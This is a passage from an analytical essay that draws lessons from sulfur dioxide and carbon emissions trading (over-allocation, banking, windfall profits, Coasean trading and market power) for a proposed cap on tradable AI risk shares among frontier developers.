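Most of this surplus came from real cuts. Montero, in *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*, a study from the late 1990s, cites an estimate that utilities reduced their 1995 emissions by 3.9 million tons. Without those cuts they would have emitted about 9.2 million tons, slightly more than the 8.74 million allowances issued. The Phase I cap therefore required a cut of only about half a million tons, and utilities cut nearly eight times that amount.

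Utilities had good reason to save allowances, because Phase II would be much stricter and they could bank whatever they saved. In 2000, the first year of Phase II, plants emitted 11.2 million tons against 9.97 million new allowances, and EPA recorded that the bank fell by 1.2 million. Burtraw and Swift (1996), in *A New Standard of Performance*, saw a benefit in this delay because lower emissions in the early years gave lakes and forests a chance to begin recovering sooner, even if utilities used the saved allowances later.

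Some critics still thought the cap too loose. Moore (2004), in *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*, put the program's true reduction at nine million tons at most, compared with the ten million Congress announced. Moore also pointed out that plants emitted 10.6 million tons in 2001, 1.65 million above the final cap, but that cap applied only from 2010. The limit in 2001 was 9.48 million tons, which utilities legally exceeded by using banked allowances.

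Moore's stronger evidence was ecological. Fourteen years after the law passed, 41% of lakes in New York's Adirondack Mountains were still acidic. Part of the cause was nitrogen, which the sulfur cap did not cover. But even the Environmental Defense Fund, which praised the trading program, thought the country would need deeper cuts in both pollutants than the law required. These complaints are about how ambitious the cap was, and they would hold even if no utility had received more allowances than it would have used.

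### Volunteers with generous baselines

Montero did find over-allocation in one part of the program. The owner of a plant on the Phase I list could volunteer other generating units that did not have to join until 2000. Each volunteered unit received allowances for roughly what it had emitted in the late 1980s. EPA tightened the formula after environmental groups complained that it gave away too many allowances, but it still relied on old data. By 1995 some units' emissions had fallen for unrelated reasons, mainly because railroads had made low-sulfur coal from Wyoming much cheaper in the Midwest.

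Owners knew which of their units had become cleaner and tended to volunteer those, a pattern economists call adverse selection. Of 620 eligible units, 182 joined. Their combined emissions had fallen from 1.38 million tons in 1985 to 0.97 million in 1993, before joining could have affected them. Emissions from the units that stayed out had risen from 2.10 million to 2.51 million tons over the same period.

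The volunteers received about 1,329,000 allowances for 1995 and emitted 853,000 tons, leaving 476,000 allowances spare. To work out how much of this surplus came from emission cuts, Montero estimated how each unit's emission rate would have changed after 1993 if it had not joined, given its distance from the Wyoming coalfields, its equipment and state pollution rules. On this estimate, the volunteers would have emitted about 1,079,000 tons, so they had cut 226,000 tons and the other 250,000 spare allowances were excess. The split is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the cut runs from 74,000 to 378,000 tons.

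Some volunteers joined because they could cut emissions cheaply, and others to avoid stricter limits on nitrogen oxides later, but excess allowances mattered most. In one of Montero's models, an average coal-burning unit had a 32% chance of joining, while one with a large excess (one standard deviation above the mean) had an 84% chance.

The excess did little damage to the program as a whole because it made up only about 7% of the allowances banked in 1995. It is less clear whether the voluntary option was worth having. The option saved utilities about $49 million in 1995, but the excess allowances would let them emit more later. If each extra ton did $300 of harm, the option caused a net loss of about $2 million, with a confidence interval from a $25 million loss to a $21 million gain. Under EPA's much higher estimate of the harm, the loss would be several hundred million dollars.

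Montero's data end in 1995, but EPA's totals put a limit on the later excess. Over the five years of Phase I, these volunteers received about 5.5 million allowances and emitted about 3.2 million tons, leaving a surplus of 2.3 million. Even if they made no cuts and the whole surplus was excess, it would be only a fifth of the final bank.

An AI regime with voluntary entry could have the same problem. Suppose a small developer outside the cap imposed 20 units of risk in the past and has already decided to abandon its most dangerous project, which will reduce its risk to 5 units. If it can join and receive a share based on its past risk, it will get 15 units more than it needs. A developer planning to expand would stay out.

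### Errors in a risk budget

No regulator has issued AI risk allowances, but the pollution cases suggest how a surplus could arise. In the four-developer example, A, B and C together impose 200 units of risk a year, and the government sets a budget of 100. If assessors overestimated past risk at 600 units, a government that wanted to halve it would issue 300, and the developers could carry on as before with 100 units to spare.

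If the assessors later corrected their method, assessed risk would fall from 600 to 200, and the companies could present this as a two-thirds cut. To prove them wrong, someone would have to estimate what the risk would have been without the cap. Ellerman and Buchner had economic data and verified emissions to make such an estimate for carbon, but a 6% error in their baseline would still have erased nearly all of their result. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by up to a factor of ten.

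Underestimating risk is more dangerous. Suppose the true baseline risk is 600 units, but assessors consistently report a third of it. They report 200 units, the government sets a budget of 100, and every developer complies. The true risk is then 300 units, a 3% chance of catastrophe each year instead of the intended 1%. Over ten years, that is a 26% chance instead of 10%. This is not over-allocation by Ellerman and Buchner's definition, since the developers did halve their risk, but the cap allows three times as much risk as the government believes.

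A pollution regulator would soon discover an error of that size. According to EPA, the sulfur dioxide monitors on American smokestacks were typically within 3% of a reference test in 1999, and European regulators could see their surplus of allowances in verified emissions reports about 16 months after trading began. A risk budget would use the assessors' estimates both to set the limit and to check compliance with it, so if the estimates were all too low by the same factor, the check would not reveal the error.

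A market price for risk allowances would not reveal that risk assessments were too low. The price of European emission allowances fell because traders learned that measured emissions were lower than they had thought. Developers would need allowances to cover their assessed risk, so traders would base prices on the assessments. Allowances could still be scarce and expensive if those assessments were three times too low.

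A run of safe years would also be weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a regulator initially thinks a 1% and a 3% yearly risk equally likely. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% if the risk is 1%, and 74% if it is 3%. After ten such years, the regulator should therefore still see a 45% chance that the risk is 3%. Smaller accidents could provide evidence sooner, but only if assessors knew how such accidents relate to catastrophes.

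Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, considered AI risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may proceed. They also warned that a limit on estimated risk rewards companies for producing low estimates. They recommended using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safety measures, and basing decisions mainly on those thresholds. Under a system of tradable risk shares, a developer's right to operate would instead depend directly on the risk estimate.

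### Banking unused risk

Banking made the Acid Rain Program's early cuts worthwhile and could do the same for safety work. A developer that could not save its unused share would have little reason to go below its limit. Banking also leaves the total probability almost unchanged if the risk assessments are right. A developer that imposes 60 units of risk this year and 140 next year creates a 1.99% chance of catastrophe over the two years, about the same as imposing 100 in each.

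But if the assessments are wrong, banking carries the error forward. A developer whose risk is assessed at 60 units but is really 100 could save 40 units it had already used. The EU's ban on carrying Phase 1 allowances into Phase 2 contributed to the price collapse, but it also kept the surplus from weakening the next cap.

The timing is also worse for AI. The AI Futures Project expects the early months of its proposed regime to be safer than the later ones, so developers would probably save allowances while their models were relatively weak and use them when the models were most dangerous. If they left 30% of a 100-unit annual budget unused for five years, as utilities did in Phase I, they would save 150 units and could legally impose 250 units of risk in the sixth year.

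When a company saves sulfur allowances for later, its lower emissions in the meantime leave less acid in the soil, which partly offsets the later emissions. But avoiding an AI catastrophe last year does not reduce this year's risk, except by allowing more time to prepare. This is a strong reason to restrict banking. A regulator could let saved risk shares expire after a year, or require developers to give up two saved units for each unit of new risk, which would preserve some reward for early safety work. It could also reduce all developers' savings whenever assessors found that they had been underestimating risk, though developers would then trust the banking system less.

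### Conservative estimates and a shrinking cap

A defender of risk budgets could reply that a regulator doesn't need accurate estimates if it errs on the side of caution. The regulator could multiply every assessment by three before comparing it with the developer's share. True risk would then stay within the intended 100 units if assessors had understated it threefold, and within about 33 if they had been right.

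Applying a multiplier to assessed risk adds caution only if the government sets the budget as an absolute number. If the government promises to halve past risk and applies a multiplier of three to the baseline too, the budget also triples and the added caution disappears. Large multipliers also require deep cuts. To guard a 100-unit budget against a tenfold error, the regulator would have to hold developers to 10 units of assessed risk. Developers assessed at 200 units would then need to cut by 95% instead of half, which would give them a strong incentive to contest the multiplier. A single multiplier also can't correct errors that differ between companies.

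The other remedy is to lower the cap every year, so that any initial excess eventually disappears. The EU has done this since 2013, and it later added a reserve that withholds allowances from auction when the surplus is large. But a true limit that starts at 300 units and falls by 20% a year takes about five years to reach 100, while the AI Futures Project's full-speed scenario lasts only a year and a half. The assessments could also become less accurate as models advance, so true risk might rise while the official cap fell.

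A shrinking cap also needs lasting political support. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) reported in January that energy-intensive industries and some European governments were already lobbying to weaken key parts of the EU system before its 2026 review.

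## Why free allowances produced windfall profits

European power companies profited from free allowances even though, as a group, they received fewer than they needed and had to buy the rest. Higher electricity prices brought in far more than those purchases cost. Better emissions data would not have prevented this, because the extra profit came from the way markets set prices.

### Why a free allowance is still a cost

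When a coal plant runs, its owner uses up allowances it could have sold. Economists call this lost income an opportunity cost, and it is the same whether the owner bought the allowances or received them free.

Suppose a plant emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity, and an allowance to emit one tonne sells for €20. Each MWh uses up allowances worth €18. If the coal for each MWh costs €25 and the electricity sells for €30, the owner earns €5 by running the plant but €18 by leaving it idle and selling the allowances. The owner will therefore run it only if the electricity price reaches €43. Other owners make the same calculation, so electricity becomes scarce at the old price, and the price rises until enough plants run to meet demand.

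If pass-through is 80%, the price rises by €14.40 per MWh. An owner that received 90% of its allowances free pays €1.80 for the rest, so it gains €12.60. An owner that had to buy them all would lose €3.60. Customers pay the extra €14.40 in both cases, so free allocation does not protect them from the cost of the cap.

The same arithmetic works for any product, if the company's sales stay the same:

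windfall per unit = allowance cost per unit × (pass-through + free fraction − 1)

At 80% pass-through, free allowances for 20% of emissions would be enough for the coal plant to break even. Anything above that is profit.

This assumes that the free allocation is fixed in advance. With updating, prices rise less and windfalls are smaller.

Electricity is also more complicated than one coal plant, because in any hour the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price for all of them. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 Cost Pass Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector*, give typical emission rates of 0.85 tonnes per MWh for coal and 0.48 for gas. If a gas plant sets the price and passes on its whole allowance cost, a €20 allowance raises the price by €9.60 and has these effects, in euros per MWh:

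| Plant | Allowance cost | Gain if it buys all its allowances | Gain if 90% are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 17.00 | −7.40 | 7.90 |
| Gas | 9.60 | 0.00 | 8.64 |
| Nuclear | 0.00 | 9.60 | 9.60 |

The nuclear plant gains the most, though it receives no allowances. It would gain as much if the government auctioned the allowances, so its profit comes from its low emissions. Free allocation accounts only for the difference between the last two columns, which is largest for the coal plant.

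### Estimates for power companies

Sijm and colleagues estimated how much of the cost of allowances power producers passed through to electricity prices in Germany and the Netherlands. They took the prices at which traders bought electricity during 2005 for delivery in 2006, subtracted the cost of fuel, and estimated how closely the remainder followed the cost of allowances. They found pass-through of 78% in peak hours and 80% in off-peak hours in the Netherlands, and 117% in peak hours and 60% in off-peak hours in Germany.

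A rate of 117% probably means that something else, such as the rising price of gas, was also pushing up electricity prices. The estimates also depended on the period, and the Dutch peak rate was 38% when estimated from data only up to July. Sijm and colleagues settled on a range of 60–100% for the two countries and warned that the figures should be treated with caution.

They also compared German day-ahead electricity prices with prices in the same hours of 2004, before the EU ETS began, and concluded that companies had fully passed on the cost of allowances. The link between allowance prices and electricity prices weakened briefly in September 2005, when Germans were publicly debating whether companies should charge customers for allowances they had received free.

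At an allowance price of €20, Sijm and colleagues estimated that Dutch power producers made a windfall of €300–600 million a year, about half the value of their free allowances. In one of their calculations, the four largest companies emitted about 37.5 million tonnes a year and received 35 million allowances. At 50% pass-through, higher power prices would bring them €375 million. Buying the other 2.5 million allowances they needed would cost €50 million, leaving a windfall of €325 million.

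The profits did not all come at once. The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated that the same four companies gained only €19 million in 2005, because it assumed they had already sold 90% of that year's electricity in 2003 and 2004, when allowance prices were low.

Evidence from Spain is more direct, because Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant could study individual companies' costs and wholesale market bids. They found average pass-through of more than 80%, and higher rates when demand was high, according to NBER's *Pass-Through of Emissions Charges in Electricity Markets* (2014). *Emission Costs in Electricity Markets*, a summary from the Madrid university UC3M, puts the companies' windfall at 80% of their emissions costs, which is what the formula gives if all their allowances were free.

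The largest figures for the power sector come from a forecast, Point Carbon's *EU ETS Phase II* (2008), which the environmental organization WWF commissioned. It estimated that fossil-fuel power plants in Germany, Britain, Spain, Italy and Poland would make windfall profits of €23–71 billion between 2008 and 2012. It assumed an allowance price of €21–32 and pass-through of 75–100% in Germany, Britain and Spain and 45–65% in Poland. The range for Italy was 0–75%, because electricity prices there had shown no clear relation to the price of allowances.

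Germany accounted for €14–34 billion of the total. The government gave German plants only 68% of the allowances they needed, leaving them about 108 million short each year. At €21 each, buying the rest would cost about €11 billion over the five years. Even after this expense, the plants would make a windfall profit of €22 billion, because with full pass-through, higher electricity prices would bring in about €33 billion.

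The forecast was too high because allowance prices fell sharply during the recession. The yearly average prices in *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS 2008-2019* (de Bruyn, Juijn and Schep, 2021) have a mean of about €14 for those five years. Windfalls in Point Carbon's formula are proportional to the allowance price, so at €14, with everything else unchanged, the five countries' total would have been roughly €15–31 billion.

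Point Carbon's analysts blamed the windfalls on the political decision to give the allowances away, and did not accuse the companies of doing anything improper. If generators ignored the price of allowances, dirty plants would keep running when cleaner ones could replace them, and the cap would not work in the power sector. The EU largely stopped giving free allowances to power companies in 2013.

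### The dispute over steel and fuel

Steelmakers and oil refiners also received free allowances, but many of their foreign competitors needed none. A European steelmaker that raised its prices could lose customers to imports, which was the main argument for continuing to give it free allowances. If it could raise its prices despite this competition, it was making windfall profits too.

In *Does the energy intensive industry obtain windfall profits through the EU ETS?*, De Bruyn, Markowska and colleagues (2010) at the Dutch consultancy CE Delft compared European prices of fuels, steel and plastics with prices in America and Asia, then checked whether the European prices moved with the price of allowances. They did the study for the European Climate Foundation, which funds climate advocacy. They found roughly full pass-through of the allowance price for most of the products, but only about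 a third for polystyrene. If full pass-through held for everything that refineries and steelmakers sold, the two industries would have made €14 billion in windfall profits between 2005 and 2008.

The researchers compared their task to "finding a needle in a haystack". Full pass-through would have raised the price of gasoline by 0.0015 euros a gallon for each one-euro rise in the allowance price. Their central estimate was 0.008 euros, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0001 to 0.015, or about 7% to 1,000% of full pass-through. They found no significant short-run effect when they compared European plastics prices with Asian ones, but they thought that model too unreliable to settle the question.

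A later study by CE Delft and the German research institute Oeko-Institut for the European Commission covered more industries. Oeko-Institut's *Industry pass-through of ETS-related costs* gives pass-through rates of 80–100% for refineries and 55–85% for iron and steel.

In a 2021 study commissioned by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, de Bruyn and colleagues estimated that 15 industries in 19 countries gained €26–46 billion from 2008 to 2019 by passing on the cost of free allowances. They relied mainly on earlier pass-through rates. Selling surplus allowances and using cheap offset credits brought the total to between €30 billion and just over €50 billion.

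Steelmakers alone gained about €12–16 billion in this estimate, although they received fewer allowances than they needed over the period. Nearly all of their gain therefore depends on the assumption that they passed 55–75% of the cost of allowances on to their customers.

The steel industry disputes those rates. Responding to an earlier CE Delft report for Carbon Market Watch, the European steel association EUROFER (2016) objected that the researchers had used production costs at a single Japanese plant as a stand-in for European steel prices. It also said they had ignored steelmakers' electricity costs, which had risen because power companies were passing on their own allowance costs. EUROFER added in a 2021 question-and-answer page, *EU Emissions Trading System*, that the 2010 study had left out the prices of iron ore and scrap.

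EUROFER also commissioned NERA Economic Consulting to review the evidence. According to EUROFER, the review showed that researchers had failed to consider how raising prices would affect steelmakers' market share. EUROFER cites an estimate by the consultancy Vivid Economics that European steelmakers would lose 21–22% of their market share with pass-through of about 80% and allowances at €30.

De Bruyn and colleagues responded to this objection in 2021 by subtracting profits lost to foreign competitors. The correction reduced the steel industry's gain by only about 5%, but it relied on American data about how readily buyers switch to imports. They also argued that prices can rise even if most companies never decide to charge for their free allowances. The least efficient producers have to buy many of their allowances and need a higher price to stay in business, and other producers then sell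 at that price too.

A more independent review, funded by the European Commission and a Swedish research program, supports some of the industry's doubts. In *Carbon cost pass-through in industrial sectors*, Neuhoff and Ritz (2019) concluded that pass-through in most industries was probably below 50%. Some of the confidence intervals they collected for steel and cement included both zero and 100%. Neuhoff had also worked on the German and Dutch study, so the lower figures for industry do not reflect a general disbelief in pass-through.

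Neuhoff and Ritz also roughly estimated pass-through for steel from the fall in the allowance price in April 2006. The average steel company lost 1.8% of its stock market value. The drop in the value of its surplus allowances was equal to 1.3% of the company's value, so investors apparently expected only a small further loss from lower steel prices, which implies pass-through of about 7%. At that rate, the 2021 study's low estimate of what steelmakers gained from pass-through, before subtracting lost sales, would fall from €12.3 billion to about €1.6 billion.

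The evidence for large windfalls is therefore strong for electricity and weak for steel. But in July 2026 the campaign group Sandbag (2026) was still defending its claim that free allowances would give steelmakers windfall profits until 2030, against objections from the German producer Thyssenkrupp.

Neuhoff and Ritz explain the difference in pass-through between electricity and steel with a simple model in which some companies need allowances and others do not. If all of them sell the same product and can expand at constant cost, pass-through equals the number of companies that need allowances divided by the total number of companies plus one. With three companies that all need allowances, pass-through is 3/4, or 75%. If three foreign companies that need none join the market, it falls to 3/7, or 43%.

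A study that Neuhoff and Ritz cite found the same pattern in American oil refining. When costs rose for a single refining company, it passed almost none of the increase on to customers. Refiners passed on about 20% when costs rose across a region, about 35% when they rose across the United States, and nearly all of the increase when they rose worldwide.

### Regulated prices in the Acid Rain Program

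American utilities also received free allowances, but when the Acid Rain Program began, many could not charge customers for the allowances' market value. State commissions set these utilities' prices to cover actual costs plus a permitted return on investment, and the 1990 law left that system in place. A free allowance had cost the utility nothing, so a commission had no reason to let it charge customers for one.

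If a regulator had set the price for the coal plant described above, it would have allowed an increase of €1.80 per MWh to cover the allowances the owner had to buy, instead of the €14.40 that the market produced. The owner would have made no windfall, and customers would have kept the €12.60 difference. A regulator could also require a utility that sold spare allowances to use the proceeds to lower its prices.

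How much of the value customers received depended on each state's rules. Some states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, and generators that sold at market prices there could profit as European ones did. Windfalls therefore require market pricing as well as free allowances. Point Carbon noted that Poland and Italy still regulated what households and businesses paid, so power companies there might not collect the full windfall.

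A disadvantage of regulated prices is that customers who pay almost nothing for the allowances used to generate their electricity have little reason to use less of it, so utilities have to make more of the emission cuts at their plants.

### When AI risk shares would be profitable

Claims about windfall profits for AI developers are all inferred from the power sector. Free shares could produce such profits only if the cap forced developers to reduce risk, because otherwise the shares would be worthless.

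Companies can still profit from a loose cap while everyone believes it is tight. Sijm and colleagues' price data end in March 2006, a month before the first emissions reports revealed that Europe had surplus allowances. Until then, power companies had been charging for allowances that were not actually scarce. Such a mistake could last longer in AI because a regulator could not check risk estimates as easily as emissions.

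For developers to earn windfall profits, prices for AI services would also have to rise, but the comparison with electricity is less straightforward here. A coal plant uses up allowances with every MWh, whereas a developer might create most of its risk while training and testing a new model. Once the model was finished, answering another question would use no risk shares, so the shares would not add to the cost of that answer. They could still raise prices, but only by leaving customers with fewer or weaker models.

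If assessors attributed risk to the use of models, shares would work more like carbon allowances. Suppose that running an AI agent for a month used up shares worth $100. If the developer passed 60% of that cost on to customers and received 90% of the shares free, it would raise its price by $60, pay $10 for shares and gain $50. Like the nuclear plant, a rival with a much safer agent might need hardly any shares but could charge the same higher price.

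That example assumes that developers can sell their shares. If a government banned trade to avoid windfalls, using a share would no longer mean giving up income from a sale. But a binding cap can still create profits, because it also limits what a developer's rivals may sell.

Suppose three identical developers sell the same AI service, which costs $40 a unit to provide. If they sell Q million units in total, the price is $100 minus Q. Each developer chooses how much to sell based on what the others sell. With no cap, each sells 15 million units at $55 and makes a profit of $225 million.

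If each developer's free, unsaleable share limits it to 10 million units, total output falls from 45 million to 30 million units, the price rises to $70, and each developer's profit rises by a third, to $300 million. No developer would make this cut alone, because its profit would fall to $200 million if the other two kept selling 15 million units each. The cap therefore has the same effect as an agreement among the developers to restrict output, which competition law normally forbids.

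If the limit were tightened to 5 million units each, the price would be $85 and profits would fall back to $225 million, their level without a limit. In this example, a regulator could therefore cut output by up to two thirds before leaving the developers worse off. These numbers depend on the assumed demand, but a limit can raise profits even if shares are not traded and have no market price.

Competition from older models and from open models, which anyone can download and run, could prevent these profits if users of those models did not need risk shares. Suppose customers would switch to such models once the capped service cost more than $60. Each developer would then sell 10 million units at $60 and earn $200 million, which is less than without the cap. If customers would not switch until the price rose above $65, each developer would earn $250 million, which is more than without the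 cap. At a price of $62.50, each developer would earn the same with or without the cap.

Alternative models can hold prices down only if they are good enough for the customer's task and there is enough computing power to run them for everyone who switches. An older model may be adequate for summarizing documents but useless for a research problem that only the newest models can solve, so developers could make windfall profits on some services and none on others. If the cap slowed the leading models while open ones continued to improve, customers would have less reason to pay extra, and the windfall would shrink. But if the government extended the cap to open models because they had become dangerous too, it would remove the competition that was holding prices down.

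## Whether trading cancels the effect of the starting shares

Economists who defend grandfathering answer most complaints about who gets the free allowances by arguing that, if companies can trade, the starting shares affect companies' wealth but not how much each one pollutes. Ronald Coase published the general idea in *The Problem of Social Cost* in 1960, and David Montgomery applied it to pollution permits in 1972. If the argument holds, a government can hand out allowances in whatever way gets the law passed, because trading will move them to the companies that would find it most expensive to do without them.

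### Why the starting share drops out

In the four-developer example, suppose the cheapest way to stay within the budget of 100 units is for A to use 40, B 25, C 15 and D 20. If the government divides the budget by past risk, A starts with 75 units, B with 15, C with 10 and D with none. A then sells 35 units, 10 to B, 5 to C and 20 to D. If the government instead gives each developer 25, A buys 15 units, 10 from C and 5 from D. Each developer uses the same amount in both cases, but A is better off under grandfathering by the value of 50 units, because it sells 35 instead of buying 15.

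An example with invented costs shows why A would sell. Developers cut risk by paying for precautions or abandoning projects, and each further unit costs more to cut than the last. Suppose each unit cut raises the cost of cutting the next by $0.1 million for A, $2.2 million for B and C, and $1.1 million for D. Without a cap, D would impose 30 units. With 75 units, A can cut one more for about $7.5 million, while B would pay about $33 million for an extra unit. A keeps cutting and selling until its next cut costs as much as the others will pay. A is then down to 40 units and the price is $11 million per unit, so the 50 units are worth $550 million.

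The same reasoning works for any costs. If a developer starts with s units and uses u, and the price is p, its total cost is:

cost of cutting risk to u + p × u − p × s

The last term is a fixed sum of money. It makes the developer richer, but the same u minimizes the total whatever s is.

This result depends on four conditions: trading is cheap, no company is large enough to move the price, companies minimize their costs, and a company's share does not depend on what it does later. Updating violates the last condition because s then grows with u.

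Trading costs can matter just as much. Suppose lawyers and assessors cost the buyer $6.5 million for every unit traded. If A started with 75 units, it would sell only 25 and use the other 50, and D would use 15. If all four started with 25, A would end up with about 32 and D would keep its 25.

### Tests in Los Angeles and Europe

The prediction is hard to test because regulators usually give more allowances to companies they expect to emit more. Allowances and emissions then rise together even if neither affects the other.

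A lottery in Los Angeles avoided this problem. The city's RECLAIM program, which began in 1994, capped nitrogen oxide emissions from 392 facilities and gave them a shrinking number of free permits. Regulators worried that companies would all run short at the end of the year, so they randomly assigned each facility to a permit year starting in either January or July. From January to June, the July group still had its larger allocation from the previous permit year, about 13% more permits on average than the January group.

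Fowlie and Perloff (2008), in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, found that 10% more permits were associated with 4–5% more emissions. When they used only the differences in permits that the lottery had created, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. In a 2004 draft, they had concluded that allocations did affect emissions, especially at companies with high trading costs.

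The lottery result is limited evidence that trading cancels the effect of the starting shares. J-PAL's *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*, a summary of the published study, notes that the estimates were too imprecise to rule out effects large enough to matter. Facilities could also use their permits at any time in their twelve-month cycle, so a temporary difference in allocation gave them little reason to change their plans. Fowlie and Perloff could not test whether a permanently larger allocation changes long-term investment, which would matter more for AI.

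The best European test comes from power companies, most of which lost their free allowances in 2013. Those in eight countries, mostly in central and eastern Europe, kept a large part of theirs. Zaklan (2023), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, compared the two groups and found that losing free allowances had no significant effect on emissions for the sector as a whole. Companies that lost free allowances bought more instead.

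In a 2021 presentation of the study, Zaklan reported that matched companies that lost their allowances emitted about 6% less. The margin of error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 17% fall to a 5% rise, so a moderate effect remains possible. Emissions fell by 14–19% among the smallest quarter of companies, which produced less than 1% of the sector's emissions, perhaps because trading was relatively expensive for them or they managed their allowances less carefully. Zaklan concludes that governments can use free allowances in political bargaining without much distortion, provided the setting is comparable.

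Other evidence on power companies is mixed. CE Delft's *Delaying the phase out of free EU ETS allowances* (2026) cites a study of Spanish coal plants that found no systematic link between free allowances and production, but Bogachev and Venmans cite research on the 2013 change suggesting that companies with fewer free allowances cut their emissions more.

Manufacturers cut emissions when they lost free allowances. In 2021 the EU shortened its list of industries that qualified for the most generous allocation. Alder, Franzmeyer and Hattemer (2025), in *From Free to Fee*, found that companies in the removed industries lost about half their free allowances and cut emissions by more than 10% compared with companies that stayed on the list. Willemaers (2025), in *Cutting Free Allocation Cuts Emissions*, estimated that a plant's emissions fell by about 3.5% for each additional 10 percentage points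 of free allocation it lost.

These results do not refute Coase, because manufacturers' allocations depend on how much they produce. In an example from Alder and colleagues, a steelworks that makes 200,000 tonnes a year receives 324,000 free allowances if its industry is on the list and 97,200 if it is not. Leaving the list therefore makes each tonne of steel less profitable, which gives the company a reason to make less. Alder and colleagues did find that turnover and employment fell by about as much as emissions, though Willemaers found no clear short-run change in company accounts.

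Some companies may not treat a free allowance as money. Zaklan cites a Belgian study in which industrial companies invested more in cutting emissions when they were short of allowances than when they had a surplus, although the allowance price gave the same incentive in both cases. A company with little cash may also struggle to buy the allowances it needs. Marchioro found that French plants facing stricter permit limits were at least 50% more likely to leave the EU system, and up to 120% more likely if they were their owner's only plant. The dirtiest plants were the most likely to leave, so lack of cash is at most part of the explanation.

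Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins had similarly mixed results in their review, *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (2011). They found support in some trading programs, but not all, for the claim that starting shares don't affect the final use of allowances.

### When one company can move the price

Hahn showed in 1984 that trading does not cancel the effect of the starting shares when one company has market power. A dominant company with allowances to sell holds some back to raise the price, and one that needs allowances buys fewer to lower it. The remedy in Hahn's theory is to give the dominant company exactly as many allowances as it would use in a competitive market, so that it does not trade.

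In the example, suppose A chooses how much to trade knowing that its trades will move the price, while the other three take the price as given.

| A's starting share | Price per unit | A's use | D's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | $19.8 million | 56 | 12 |
| 40 | $11.0 million | 40 | 20 |
| 25 | $7.2 million | 33 | 23 |

With a starting share of 75, A sells only 19 units instead of 35, and the price nearly doubles. Hahn's remedy works when A starts with 40, but the regulator must know in advance that 40 is the right number, and one of the main attractions of trading is that nobody needs this information.

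Hintermann (2015), in *Market power in emission permit markets*, showed that the remedy also fails when allowance prices affect product prices. A power company that has to buy allowances can still gain when their price rises, as the windfall profits showed. The German company RWE emitted 443 million tonnes in the first phase of the EU system and received 414 million free allowances. Under Hintermann's lowest assumption, each extra euro on the allowance price added €0.40 to the price of a megawatt-hour. RWE generated 656 million megawatt-hours, so one extra euro would have raised its revenue by about €262 million, but the cost of the 29 million allowances it lacked by only €29 million.

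All ten large power companies that Hintermann studied stood to gain in this way. To see whether any acted on it, Hintermann looked for companies that at some point held more allowances than they needed for the entire three years. Such a surplus would normally be wasteful, since leftover allowances expired at the end of the phase, but buying the extra allowances could push up the price. Six of the ten companies held a surplus at some point.

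Hintermann then considered two innocent explanations for the surpluses, speculation and caution. A company betting on a price rise should have sold its surplus before the phase ended, but RWE, E.ON and EdF were still taking in more allowances than they gave up in the final months, and Vattenfall, Suez and EnBW sold only some of their surplus. A cautious company might have kept a reserve in case its emissions were higher than expected, which could explain the holdings of E.ON and EdF. But RWE and Vattenfall held more than they would have needed even at the 95th percentile of his emissions forecast.

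Hintermann calls manipulation likely for RWE and Vattenfall and possible for the other four, but says there is no conclusive proof, because nobody outside the companies knows what they expected. Four companies held no excess, which rules out collusion by the whole group. The market was not very concentrated. The Herfindahl index, which is the sum of squared market shares and equals 1 for a monopoly, was 0.02. Among plants that had traded by April 2006, which held about half the allowances, it was 0.08, well below the level that would usually worry a competition authority. Hintermann thinks manipulation was most plausible in the first year or two, when many companies had not yet begun to trade.

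Studies of the Acid Rain Program found no sign of manipulation, but they did not consider the effect of allowance prices on electricity prices, which state regulators often controlled. The evidence of manipulation is stronger in California, where generators sold at market prices. Fowlie and Perloff cite research showing that some generators used their purchases of RECLAIM permits to push up electricity prices in 2000 and 2001.

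### Trading between a few AI developers

Nobody has traded an AI risk share, so the tests above can only suggest how such a market would work. They support Coase most strongly where many companies trade something that everyone measures in the same way. The EU system covers about 11,000 installations, while the AI Futures Project's example has three leading AI companies.

In the four-developer example, the Herfindahl index is 0.60 when shares follow past risk, and it would still be 0.29 after ideal trading. US antitrust guidelines from 2010 treated anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated. Developer A would be the only large seller, and it could do what RWE may have done while facing far less competition.

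A developer might also refuse to sell at any reasonable price. An AI developer that sells risk shares is probably selling them to a rival, whereas a German power company that sells emission allowances to a Spanish cement works is not. Suppose A has sold 15 units to B and C and still has 60. D would gain $440 million from getting 20 of them, and giving them up would cost A $200 million in extra precautions, so A can make at most $240 million on the sale. If competition from D would cost A more than that in lost profits, they can't agree on a price. D could try B and C, but they would also be helping a competitor, and they need their own units.

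A developer might have a better reason to refuse, such as thinking that its rival is reckless and that the assessors have missed this. This concern is reasonable because trading tends to move shares toward developers whose risk the assessors underestimate. Suppose D is twice as dangerous as its official figure. Each unit it buys covers two units of true risk, so it can outbid a more accurately assessed rival for the same share. If D buys 20 units and the others use 80, the true total is 120, which exceeds the budget even though every developer is in compliance. If D had started with nothing and could not buy, this error would have done no harm.

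Correlated risks cause a different difficulty. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, but one developer's risk may overlap with another's. Suppose B and C use such similar methods that any failure at C would also happen at B. At the least-cost division, B's 25 units and C's 15 together amount to only 25 units of actual risk, and the total for all four developers is 85 instead of 100. If A bought C's 15 units, and A's risk overlapped with nobody else's, the total would rise to 100.

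Overlap does not by itself let trading push the total risk above the cap, because the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe can never exceed the sum of their separate chances. But it does mean that a unit's effect on the total risk can depend on who holds it. Selling to D, a new competitor, might also make A, B and C hurry. Their risks would then rise, and the separate figures would be out of date as soon as the sale went through.

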